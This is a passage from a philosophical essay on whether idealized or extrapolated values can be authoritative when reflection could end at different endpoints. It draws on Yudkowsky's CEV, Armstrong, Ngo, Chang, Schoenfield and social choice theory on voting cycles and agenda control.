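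On every endpoint, some other world beats P, so it is determinately true that P isn't the best option, even though no particular world is determinately better. A person who chooses P knows that each of her idealized selves would say she could have done better, though they would disagree about which world she should have chosen. It seems reasonable to accept this in order to avoid a world that one of them would find unacceptable, but the agreement rule doesn't require her to choose P.

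Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, treats this as a separate problem. Sometimes it is indeterminate what someone morally ought to do, but she still has to do something. Telling her that the choice between A and B is unsettled doesn't help her make it, so a theory should also give her some guidance about how to act. Williams calls this the Decision Ought Challenge and compares three categories of answer.

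Whether P succeeds also depends on where the line is. If the line is above 40 but no higher than 60, only P passes. At 40, A and B pass too, and above 60 no world does. A single demanding endpoint could also leave her with no world that passes. If endpoint 1 required a score of at least 90, only A would meet it, and A already falls short on endpoint 2.

Yudkowsky's later clarification is more cautious than his "whatever", which sounds like a willingness to accept the favourite option from any endpoint. He says that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the parts of a person's extrapolation that are coherent, not that the extrapolation will produce one coherent result. Where reflection could settle into several stable states, the AI should keep the good enough options open and not try to choose among them itself. In the example, it would prevent the world of bricks but wouldn't choose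 between A and B.

These statements don't have to conflict. In 2004 Yudkowsky was discussing which definition of extrapolation the system ends up with, and the later remark is about what the AI should do once it has one. But an accident in choosing the definition can hide the disagreement that is supposed to make the AI cautious. Suppose the bird outside the window distracts a programmer, who then writes a definition that can lead to endpoints 1 and 3 but not 2. Both rank the four worlds in the same order, with A first, then P, B and bricks. The AI would find complete agreement and go ahead with A.

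### Pizza

Arbital contrasts paperclips with pizza toppings. The AI leaves the toppings alone because people's extrapolated wishes about them don't agree. If those wishes didn't agree even about paperclips, the builders should suspect that they have chosen a silly definition.

The same article gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these circular preferences, but it isn't hard to help her. A helper could give her whichever topping she would pick from all three at once, or the one she would enjoy most. He could let her choose her own topping and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or he could work out what she would ask for if someone explained that her preferences were circular. If her answer would vary wildly with the wording of the explanation, he could use one of the other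 methods instead.

Some responses are clearly worse. He could refuse to have anything to do with her until her preferences were consistent. He could bring her green peppers because he likes them himself. If she is a vegetarian, he could bring her pepperoni because she would love the taste.

This is a good example of tolerance, and it includes path dependence, since her answer may depend on how the explanation goes. There are several decent ways to treat her and several bad ones, and we can tell them apart without a theory. But the example works partly because so little is at stake. She loses almost nothing if she gets pineapple when another decent method would have given her mushrooms, so the example doesn't show that we should be equally relaxed about A and B.

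### Armstrong's adequate synthesis and Ngo's indefinability

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, aims for an adequate result. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, he describes the task as having an AI extract a consistent reward function, a single scoring of outcomes, from inconsistent data about one person's preferences and values. He leaves aside conflicts between people, which he considers the easier case. In his later research agenda, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, definitions, learning method and the process that combines the preferences into an "adequate utility function".

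*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* outlines how an AI would combine a person's partial preferences, which are simple comparisons of the form "this is better than that". Each is tied to the mental model the person was using when she made it. The AI sorts them by level, so that a wish for a cigarette would go on a lower level than a wish not to want cigarettes. It combines them from the highest level down and updates its procedure after each level. The result is a utility function over entire histories of the world.

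A utility function like this would rank A against B, so Armstrong, unlike the later Yudkowsky, wouldn't leave the question open. A different way of combining the same preferences might reverse the ranking. Starting from the highest level also favours desires about desires, and Harriet's wish not to be sadistic raised the question of why such desires should win. Armstrong only wants an adequate result, so he doesn't have to show that his order is uniquely correct, but he does need some way to tell whether a result is adequate.

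The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that a complete resolution would be acceptable. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, he defines "moral indefinability" as the idea that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas and is as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we would like. He thinks moral intuitions evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, under selection pressures that sometimes conflicted, so we shouldn't expect them to yield consistent answers to very new problems. Many moral concepts also have fuzzy edges. There is no sharp line between tables and desks, and people can't define "alive" in a way that clearly sorts viruses, fires and embryos. Ngo expects contentment and boredom to have similarly unclear boundaries.

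He concludes that we may have to accept theories with features we now regard as defects. A theory might endorse neither side of an important question. It might endorse a vague claim but reject every precise version of it. It might apply one set of principles when the number of lives at stake is below an arbitrary threshold and a different set above it.

Ngo doesn't think idealization gets around this. He thinks a person has no canonical idealized version, and that even if she had one, that version might be convinced by his arguments and also decide not to look for a precise theory. The only way he sees to complete ethics is to raise future generations without the intuitions that prevent it, and he finds that thought horrifying.

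Ngo thinks people can often do well enough anyway, but his reason supports the tolerance argument only if they don't push their values to extremes. He has been torn between measuring welfare by satisfied preferences and measuring it by how good experiences feel. Someone who fully committed to good experiences would kill everyone who wasn't maximally happy if she could replace them with people who were. Whatever precise definition of welfare she used, she would look for edge cases where she could push it to extremes. Ngo therefore keeps his idea of welfare vague, and says we can move in the direction of "lots of good things" without going as far as possible.

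Vague values can guide moderate actions, because the reasonable ways of making those values precise mostly agree about such actions. They agree much less about extreme actions. Someone who wants as much value as possible has to settle on a precise version, and that choice matters a great deal.

This indeterminacy would matter for some very large questions. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that judgments about unfamiliar situations may be underdetermined. Even if a judge were consistent and knew all the relevant facts, her verdict might still depend on where she started or on details of the process that these requirements leave open. The commenter's likely cases include population ethics on an astronomical scale, the moral status of new kinds of minds, and the value of alien or posthuman civilizations. Those questions bear directly on what a very powerful AI should do with the long-term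 future.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

If rewiring counted as a procedure, the table would gain a fourth endpoint. Bricks might score 100 on it and everything else 10, and then no world would be determinately better than any other. Dropping endpoint 2 from the original three would instead settle every comparison. In general, adding an endpoint can unsettle comparisons but never settle them, and removing one does the reverse. So whoever decides which endpoints are admissible can get anything from a complete ranking to none at all. They also have to decide what counts as good enough.

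The obvious person to decide which endpoints are acceptable is the one whose values are in question, using her present judgment. But if she can be trusted to grade whole sets of values, it seems she could choose her values herself, without extrapolation. If her judgment isn't that good, which was the reason for extrapolating, there is little reason to rely on her grades.

The best reply is that people can recognize failures even when they can't rank successes. A diner who can't cook or say which of five curries is best can still tell that one is burnt. Carlsmith points out that a group that can't agree on a voting procedure may still be unanimous in rejecting the one that makes everyone lose horribly. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips.

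If this is right, the person's present judgment excludes the disasters, and extrapolation provides the knowledge she needs to find something good among what remains. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules for CEV have a similar asymmetry, since they require less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. In the same essay, though, he came to think these rules might not belong in the initial dynamic, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to change.

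The reader who suggested to Carlsmith that idealization should go in small steps gave another reason to extrapolate. People who are busy fending off catastrophe or competing with each other are in a bad position to work out what is good. They might reasonably trust versions of themselves who are free of those pressures, especially about how to idealize further. But the reader also thought that the simplest version of this approach quickly loses its value once people have fixed the most urgent and obviously broken things, because they then face hard questions about which idealizations are best.

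Relying on people to recognize failures is risky because improvements can look like failures too. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He thinks something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, however well things go. In Arbital's version, the ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the result before running it, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle.

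If the Greeks reject whatever horrifies them, they get a future with the moral mistakes of ancient Greece, which CEV was supposed to prevent. If they refuse to look, they might miss a design fault that turns the world into paperclips. Yudkowsky considers appointing an unusually tolerant and broad-minded Last Judge, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. This prevents the judge from rewriting the result to suit himself, but it doesn't help him tell whether he is horrified by a disaster or by moral progress.

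People might be unable to judge some endpoints at all. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, make copies of itself, and eventually build a civilization that explores what there is to value. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts, but he loses confidence in their values as they become more alien. Eventually, deciding whether they have gone wrong seems to him more like creating an answer than discovering one. At that stage he can't recognize failures any better than he can rank successes. A and B in the table are worlds of this sort, and P may be the only one he can assess, so his present judgment would tend to favour P just because it is familiar.

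A different approach is to have idealized people judge the result. Arbital proposes extrapolating the wishes of everyone on Earth and then separately extrapolating those of the people who contributed to the project. The extrapolated contributors could approve or reject the first result but couldn't edit it. They would judge only whether it is too horrible to allow, ignoring the possibility that rejecting it would get them something they like better. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would ignore everyone else's if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result as well, the AI shuts down safely.

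The extrapolated contributors would be better informed than a Last Judge and perhaps less easily shocked. But someone has to choose a procedure for extrapolating them, and different procedures might produce contributors who disagree about what is too horrible. They might still agree about the worst cases, which could be enough. Even so, someone has to set the range of extrapolated contributors who are acceptable as judges.

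Even a good judge can pass mostly unacceptable endpoints if few of the candidates are acceptable. Suppose a judge approves every acceptable endpoint and catches 90% of the unacceptable ones, and the builders keep trying until one passes. If half of the candidates are acceptable, the judge passes 50 acceptable and 5 unacceptable ones out of every 100, so about 9% of those that pass are unacceptable. If only one in 100 is acceptable, the judge passes 10 acceptable and 99 unacceptable ones out of every 1,000, so about 91% of those that pass are unacceptable. Arbital gives a similar warning about projects that need a dozen tries to define CEV, since the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

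Being able to recognize failures is therefore enough only if reasonable procedures already lead to acceptable endpoints fairly often. The brick world is an easy case, because few plausible procedures lead there and anyone can see what is wrong with it. An endpoint that leaves out one important value might be more common and harder to notice, and if value fragility is true, it could be nearly as bad as the brick world.

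## Settling on one endpoint when none is privileged

Suppose a person has a few possible endpoints that are all good enough to act on, and nothing favours one over the others. If she acts on one, we can ask what entitles her to do so, since she would have done something quite different had she acted on another.

### Picking

Perhaps she doesn't need a reason to prefer this endpoint, just as a shopper can take one of several identical tins of soup without a reason to prefer it. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this kind of selection picking in "Picking and Choosing" (1977). As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains their distinction in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when our preferences determine which option we take, and we pick when we are indifferent between the options.

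Ullmann-Margalit (1985), in *Opting*, gives the example of someone who offers you a bowl of identical sweets and lets you take only one. Leibniz held that you cannot choose between things that are absolutely indifferent, because a choice needs a reason. But you can still take one. It would be silly to go without, so you have a reason to take a sweet, even though you have none to take that particular sweet.

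Picking also happens when reasons rule out some options but leave several open. According to *The Concept of Picking*, the agent then has to rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons, and picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing. A picker presumably has to show that she needed to take something and that nothing ruled out what she took, but not that it was better than the other options left. Yudkowsky's thirteen dice fit this description, since he thinks the system needs some starting numbers and doesn't much mind which.

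Settling on an endpoint is unlike picking a sweet because the preferences aren't symmetrical. If one of the sweets were slightly bigger, you would take it. But in the earlier table of worlds, adding a point to A on every endpoint still left it unsettled whether A was better than B. Someone deciding between A and B is torn rather than indifferent. Endpoints are also far more important than sweets, but Ullmann-Margalit says that picking needn't be trivial.

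Ullmann-Margalit places opting at the opposite end of the scale from picking. Someone opts when she makes a decision knowing that it is likely to transform her beliefs and values and that she can't take it back. Possible examples are Edward VIII giving up the throne for the woman he loved, and socialist pioneers moving to Palestine in the 1920s to become the New Jews of their ideals. The ordinary advice is to take the option that best satisfies your desires, given your beliefs. But an opter can apply only the desires she has now, knowing that she will later judge the decision by different ones, and she can't know beforehand what having those will be like.

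Going through an idealization procedure looks like a clear case of opting, because its purpose is to change the person's values. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the option an opter rejects keeps a "shadow presence" in her life. She may go on measuring her life against it, whereas someone who takes one sweet from a bowl doesn't do this with the sweets left behind.

### Parity and commitment

In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) explains why someone can be torn without being indifferent. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone then adds whipped cream to the pie, which makes it definitely tastier, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. So, as with A and B, the original pie and the sorbet can't have been equally good.

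Chang thinks the two desserts are on a par, whereas most people would conclude that they can't be compared or that you don't know your own tastes very well. Things on a par are comparable, and the difference in value between them is greater than zero but doesn't favour either one. This tends to happen when two things are roughly as good as each other overall but good in very different ways. Her main example is the choice between a career in philosophy and one in law. A slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice, and she thinks flipping a coin would be irrational.

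Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a reason to take one of them by committing to it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone else in the same position who commits to the financial security of law may have most reason to become a lawyer. A person could also drift into law because it would please her parents, without committing to anything about it. Chang considers drifting rational too, though she thinks the drifter passes up a chance to make herself who she is.

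Commitment can create reasons only within the limits set by reasons that don't come from the will. This is Chang's answer to the worry that people who could create reasons at will could give themselves reasons to murder. Applied to endpoints, this means a person could commit herself to endpoint A or endpoint B, but no commitment would give her good reason to fill the world with people eating bricks.

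Chang rejects the view, defended by Williams, that hard choices are cases of indeterminacy. She argues that if it were indeterminate what you should do, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, and the choice would not be hard. But it can be indeterminate whether A or B is better even though the wrong choice by endpoint 2's standards is 60 points worse. That difference seems enough to explain why someone would agonize over the choice. On both views, the person's existing reasons don't settle whether to choose A or B, so she has to decide.

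A more serious worry is that nothing supports committing to excitement rather than security. The reasons a commitment creates can't also be her reasons for making it, so when she commits, she seems no better off than someone picking a sweet. Chang would probably reply that this objection assumes all our reasons must come from outside us, which she thinks, following Kant, would make us slaves to our reasons. But even if Chang is right, the person could just as well have committed to security. Commitment makes more difference afterwards. Someone who committed to philosophy has more reason to continue with it than she had to start, unlike someone who chose it by flipping a coin.

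### Creating values

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith borrows Chang's contrast between being passive and being active towards one's reasons. He imagines someone who believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. If she then gets full information and asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her present situation, and what she would do is try to do what she should. She can escape this circle only by choosing without trying to match what some other version of her would choose.

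Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2004. He thought it quite unlikely that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to discover, so people would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". They can't get an answer by asking their extrapolated volitions if their extrapolated selves also have no method except asking.

Carlsmith concludes that some choices must create values instead of conforming to a standard, and that people need to make such choices throughout reflection, not only at the end. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self. On this view, a person's possible idealized selves are advisers, and the person decides how much to listen to each.

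By the definition used so far, a creative choice between A and B is still arbitrary, because nothing justifies choosing one over the other. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how it could avoid being arbitrary. He expects creative choices to differ from that of Buridan's ass, the donkey stuck between two equally good bales of hay, because they don't leave the chooser indifferent. That is true, but caring intensely about an option isn't the same as having a better reason for it. Bob, whose plans for reflection varied with his breakfast, might sincerely commit to whichever plan he happened to make, but his values would still depend on what he had eaten.

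The person's claim for her endpoint does change. The argument against authority was aimed at endpoints that were supposed to settle what had been valuable for her all along. Someone who says "this is what I'm going to stand for" isn't claiming that, so she doesn't have to take it back when she learns that she could have stood for something else. Similarly, couples don't usually think less of their marriage because they met by chance. But this defence gives up the idea under attack, that idealization determines what is valuable, so it is closer to a way of living with the argument than to a refutation of it.

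If a commitment gives someone reasons because it is an act of her own will, nobody else can make it for her. An AI that flipped a coin between A and B on her behalf would treat the two options evenhandedly, but she wouldn't have committed to anything. So the idea that commitments create reasons supports people settling their own values and, if anything, counts against having a machine do it for them.

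### Trading A+ for A

Leaving a ranking unsettled can leave a person worse off by her own standards. Suppose she has A+, which scores one point higher than A on every endpoint, and someone offers her B for it. The rule that requires all her endpoints to agree doesn't rank A+ against B, so she may accept. Then someone offers her A for B. The rule doesn't rank these either, so she may accept again. She has gone from A+ to A, which is worse on every endpoint, although the rule permitted each trade.

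This can go on for as long as the offers do. Getting A+ back is worth a point to her, so she should be willing to give up half a point for it. She may then trade A+ for B again, and B for A. After twenty rounds she is back where she started, except that she has lost ten points.

Someone who ranks neither A+ nor B above the other is in a better position than the person with circular preferences about pizza, who sees each swap as an improvement. She could decline to trade, but her ranking gives her no reason to.

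The standard reply is that she should remember her past choices. If she never accepts anything worse than an option she has already given up, she can still trade A+ for B, but afterwards she will turn down A. Chang mentions a version of this called resolute choice, in which a person follows a plan that takes account of what she has done and binds her later, and says that it lets people avoid money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone worse off. If she knew all the offers in advance, she could also avoid the loss by planning ahead, since she would see that ending with A is worse than keeping A+, but she needs memory when the offers come as a surprise.

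One objection is that if A+ is gone for good, refusing A won't bring it back. By the standards of endpoint 1, a person who keeps B when she could have A passes up 60 points because of something that no longer matters. The resolute person can answer that a policy of refusing protects her from the whole series of trades, and that it would protect her from very little if she dropped it whenever refusing seemed to leave her worse off. This answer seems right if she has reason to expect more offers, but it is less convincing if she knows this is the last one.

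The reply also makes her permissible choices path dependent. Someone who has always had B may swap it for A, while someone who got B by giving up A+ may not, even if they have the same values and options. This is easier to accept than Bob's dependence on breakfast, because we can explain why the history matters.

Chang distinguishes commitment from resolute choice. In her view, a commitment needn't take account of the past, and the person who made it can undo it in the next moment. So someone who committed to B this morning and to A this afternoon could still lose out through the bad series of trades. To avoid that, she needs to stick with a choice.

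This gives her a reason to settle on some endpoint, but not on any particular one. Similarly, a country has a good reason to have everyone drive on the same side of the road, even if neither side is better. If an AI extrapolated people's values every year with new random numbers and reached a different endpoint each time, it might keep undoing its own work. Its builders would therefore have a reason to make it keep one endpoint, even if another were equally justified.

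### Oxford and Harvard

A person who has settled on one endpoint may know that she would have settled on another if things had gone differently. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave an example from his own life, his choice to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. Philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine taught, mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the arguments. Cohen believed that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, but he continued to accept it.

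Cohen might be entitled to do this if both views were reasonable responses to the same arguments. Permissivism is the view that a body of evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) supports it with the example of palaeontologists who have read the same papers but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. She also points out that if evidence always allowed only one rational response, there would have to be an exact number of black ravens a person must see before they could rationally believe that all ravens are black.

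Roger White objects that permissivism makes our beliefs arbitrary. In his example, the evidence permits you to believe either a claim or its opposite, and you have two pills, each of which would give you one of those beliefs. You could study the evidence and form a view, or you could swallow one of the pills at random. Studying the evidence seems obviously better for reaching the truth, but if either belief would be rational, it is hard to see why a permissivist should think so.

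Schoenfield replies that people have standards for weighing evidence, and that having standards involves thinking they tend to lead to the truth. So you should refuse the pill. If it changed only your belief, you might end up with a belief your standards don't support, and if it changed your standards as well, you would end up with standards you now consider less reliable. She grants that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from some neutral standpoint, and that you can't defend your standards without relying on them. But people who think only one set of standards is rational can't defend theirs independently either.

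Schoenfield then applies this to someone who believes in God because of the community she grew up in, and who would have become an atheist elsewhere on the same evidence. Schoenfield distinguishes the worry that the believer's view might be irrational from the worry that it might be false. If a logic teacher may have slipped a reason-distorting drug into your coffee, you have both worries about your answer to a logic problem. But if theism and atheism are both rational responses to the evidence, the believer would have ended up with a rational belief wherever she grew up, so only the worry about falsehood remains. Schoenfield argues that this worry can't be enough to make her give up her belief, because it would then be enough in every case where the evidence permits two answers, and permissivism would be false.

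Some philosophers would accept that conclusion. In *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, Tokhadze (2022) offers a new argument that the same evidence can't make it rational both to believe a claim and to disbelieve it. The argument builds on White's idea that what evidence supports is an objective matter. The earlier point about evenly split runs of reflection also supports this view. Schoenfield's reply lets a person trust the standards she has now, even if she knows that a coin toss could have given her different ones, but that is hard to do for someone who began each run with the same standards.

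Her reply also works for values, but for a simpler reason. On the view that idealized attitudes make things valuable, there is no independent truth for a person's standards to lead to, so she can't refuse the pill because it would make her less accurate. But an altruist can refuse a pill that would make her an egoist because she cares about other people and would stop helping them if she took it. She needn't think that altruism is more likely to be correct. The reply is stronger for values than for beliefs, because learning that a belief came from an unreliable source is a reason to doubt it, while parents don't love their children less on learning that they could easily have had different ones.

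The same reason is available to people who shouldn't be able to rely on it. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would refuse an antidote because it would lead to fewer paperclips. Schoenfield can handle the corresponding problem for beliefs because her reply protects only rational standards. For values, we would need to say which endpoints are acceptable before we could say who is entitled to keep theirs.

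The reply also helps only people who have already reached an endpoint. Someone deciding which of two novels to read first doesn't yet have the values that either would give her, so she can't appeal to them. A programmer choosing random numbers for an AI can't appeal to the resulting values either, and is in something like the neutral standpoint from which Schoenfield grants that the options may look equally good. So a person may be entitled to keep the endpoint she has reached even if no one was entitled to send her there.

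### Leaving the choice open

Under CEV, the AI can keep options open instead of picking an endpoint. Where the spread in people's extrapolated wishes is high because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet, Yudkowsky wants the AI to wait for people to decide.

While it waits, the AI can still forbid things, which takes less agreement than steering people somewhere. Opposition also counts for more than support. This makes sense if the worry is settling too much too soon, because ruling out one bad future leaves almost all the others available, while steering towards a particular future closes off almost everything else. But prohibitions can add up. If the AI forbade A because it ranks low at endpoint 2 and B because it ranks low at endpoint 1, the world with the puppies would be the only acceptable one left in the table.

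Ullmann-Margalit suggests something similar for individuals. Someone facing a huge decision can try to break it into smaller, reversible steps. She might live with a man before deciding whether to marry him, or teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post. This isn't always possible, and it works less well if the trial changes the values by which she judges it. After a term abroad, she may be glad to stay mainly because the experience has made her into someone who likes it there.

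Yudkowsky also wants the AI to start with an arrangement that people can change later, which is one reason he favours extrapolating humanity's wishes together rather than having the AI serve each person's wishes separately. If people's shared wishes favoured being served separately, the AI could switch to that. But if it started that way, nobody's individual wishes could rewrite the rules governing how people affect each other, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try.

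If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky says the attempt "must fail visibly and safely". He also says the AI should replace itself or shut down if the extrapolation shows that people would not want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes.

All of this has drawbacks. While the AI waits, the world continues under its existing rules, and Yudkowsky's example of such a rule is that people age, get weaker and sicker, and die. Some will die before anyone reaches a decision, so waiting closes off options too. He also expected careless projects to be a growing danger, because increasing computing power makes it easier to build a self-improving AI without understanding how to give it good goals. An AI that has safely shut down can't protect anyone from the AI such a project might build.

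Caution can also make mistakes hard to fix, which is why Yudkowsky had second thoughts about his agreement rules. Rules that demand compromise are especially hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove them.

How much risk is worth taking depends on whether waiting would lead to a decision. Suppose that, given more time, the person would settle on either endpoint 1 or endpoint 2 and then get the world it ranks highest, which scores 100. Flipping a coin between A and B now scores 70 on average by the standards of either endpoint. If there is a 10% chance that a rival project destroys everything in the meantime, which scores 0, waiting is worth 90 on average. Waiting is better than flipping the coin as long as the risk is below 30%. But if she would be just as torn at the end, waiting would add that risk without any benefit.

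## How democratic outcomes can be contingent and still legitimate

Democracies regularly act on results that could easily have been different. A different law might have passed if a committee chair had put the options to the vote in another order, or if the constitution had prescribed another reasonable way of counting votes. Most people still treat the law that did pass as legitimate, meaning that officials may carry it out and that people should accept it even if they think it is mistaken.

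Legitimacy is weaker than the authority people hope their idealized selves would have. Someone who voted against a tax can accept that she has to pay it without deferring to anyone about whether it was a good idea.

### How the agenda can decide a vote

The political theorist Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), gives the example of three Junior Woodchucks deciding how to spend their troop's money. Huebert ranks the options A, B, C. Deuteronomy ranks them B, C, A, and Louis ranks them C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. Unlike the person with circular preferences about pizza, each boy has a consistent ranking, and only the majority's preference is circular.

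Suppose they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. The third option wins, whichever one it is.

| Held back | First vote | Last vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

If Louis sets the agenda, he can get his favourite, C, by holding it back until the second round. The others might not notice anything wrong, because nobody votes on B against C. But if Huebert sees what Louis is doing, he can vote for B in the first round even though he prefers A. B then beats C, and Huebert gets his second choice instead of his last.

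Cycles can involve much larger majorities. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, points out that if there are at least as many options as people, it can happen that whatever the group chooses, all but one person would prefer some particular alternative.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how much power an agenda setter could have in principle. In his model, a policy is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. People vote sincerely on two policies at a time, and the majority wins. According to *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, if there is no equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy can beat, then all the policies belong to a single cycle. An agenda setter can then start from any policy and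 reach any other through a series of majority votes.

With two or more dimensions, there is usually no equilibrium, because one exists only if the voters' ideal points balance almost perfectly around it. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to voters who don't simply prefer whichever policy is closest to their ideal point. It requires only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. McKelvey found that even then, an agenda setter can generally get a group to virtually any policy, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

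A small example shows how majorities could agree to something so bad. Suppose three people are dividing $100 and each cares only about their own share. They start with $40, $30 and $30. The first and second vote for $50, $50 and $0. The first and third then vote for $60, $0 and $10, and the second and third vote for $0, $10 and $20. A majority gained from each change, but all three now have less than they started with, and they have thrown away $70.

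The three people in this example never think ahead, and nobody else can propose anything. McKelvey's theorem proves that a path exists, but not that real politicians could find it or that voters would follow it. Feld, Grofman and Miller argue in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the voters' opinions than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near there.

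### Three winners from the same ballots

A result can also depend on the method of counting votes, even without a cycle. In another of Mackie's examples, 40 voters rank three candidates A, B, C, 35 rank them C, B, A, and 25 rank them B, C, A.

If the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins, although 60 of the 100 voters rank A last. An instant runoff eliminates B, who has the fewest first places. B's 25 supporters then count for C, who beats A by 60 to 40. But B would win a two-way contest against A by 60 to 40 and against C by 65 to 35. B also wins the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. B gets 125 points, C gets 95, and A gets 80. So each candidate wins under some rule that real organizations use.

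B beats every rival head to head, which makes B what social scientists call a Condorcet winner. Mackie gives a second set of ballots on which it is less obvious that the Condorcet winner should win. In this set, 51 voters rank the candidates A, B, C, while 35 rank them C, B, A and 14 rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner, beating both rivals by 51 to 49. But 49 people rank A last, nobody ranks B last, and B wins the Borda count by 114 points to 102. Whether A or B should win depends on whether a bare majority's first choice matters more than broad support, and people can disagree about that too.

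### Riker's attack on the popular will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded that election results can't express the will of the people. He used "populism" to mean the view that they can, which is broader than the word's usual meaning in politics today.

*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding, 2006) divides Riker's argument into two stages. The first relies on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow required that the rule work for any rankings people might have, that the group prefer one option to another if everyone does, and that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how people rank those two. He proved that any rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator. Riker inferred that no rule gives the uniquely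 correct summary of what people want, so the result depends on the rule as well as on the voters.

Riker's second argument is that even if a populist chose a reasonable rule and treated whatever it selected as the people's choice, we couldn't trust the result, because someone might have manipulated the agenda or voted insincerely, as Louis and Huebert did. He writes that "unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones" (quoted in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy*). He concludes that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham).

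Dowding explains that when Riker called results arbitrary, he meant that they couldn't reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that they were random or unpredictable. This is close to the procedural arbitrariness that threatens idealized values.

Riker still supported elections. He thought their purpose was to let voters remove bad rulers, which doesn't require the winner to represent anybody's will. One objection is that if results are arbitrary, politicians might lose however well they govern, and so have no reason to govern well. Dowding replies that they have a reason as long as good politicians are more likely to stay in office than bad ones. Even with this reply, the argument justifies elections by their tendency to produce something good.

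Mackie recalls asking someone who knew a lot about China about the country's student movement for democracy. The person replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. This doesn't follow, because if no procedure reveals the people's will, a dictator's decrees don't reveal it either.

Mackie's main reply to Riker is that the problems Riker describes hardly ever occur. In *New dimensions*, the chapter where he sums up the evidence, Mackie (2003) says that cycles are unlikely in theory and unimportant in practice. He also examines Riker's historical examples, including the claim that a contrived cycle led to the biggest event in American history, and concludes that all of them are mistaken. He demands that Riker show that manipulation is frequent, harmful and impossible to remedy, not merely possible.

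Mackie also accuses Riker of concluding that we can never rule out manipulation because we sometimes can't. Dowding agrees that Riker sometimes argues this way, and compares him to a man who didn't catch what his wife just said and decides that he can never know what she says. But he doesn't think Riker's main claim depends on this mistake. That seems right, because different voting rules can produce different results from the same ballots even when everyone votes sincerely and nobody manipulates the vote.

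### How often cycles happen

If voters ranked three options at random, about 9% of large elections would have no Condorcet winner. With ten options and 25 voters, nearly half would have none. In 2014 Adrian van Deemen surveyed evidence from 265 real elections, of which 25, or about 9%, contained a cycle. That share may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about an election if it contains a paradox. Van Deemen concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled.

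Newer evidence from national elections suggests that cycles are much rarer. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings of 424,413 respondents into rankings and worked out who would have won each two-way contest. A cycle ruled out a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for groups of voters it under-represented. They also looked for cycles further down the rankings and found them in five of 8,099 sets of three options.

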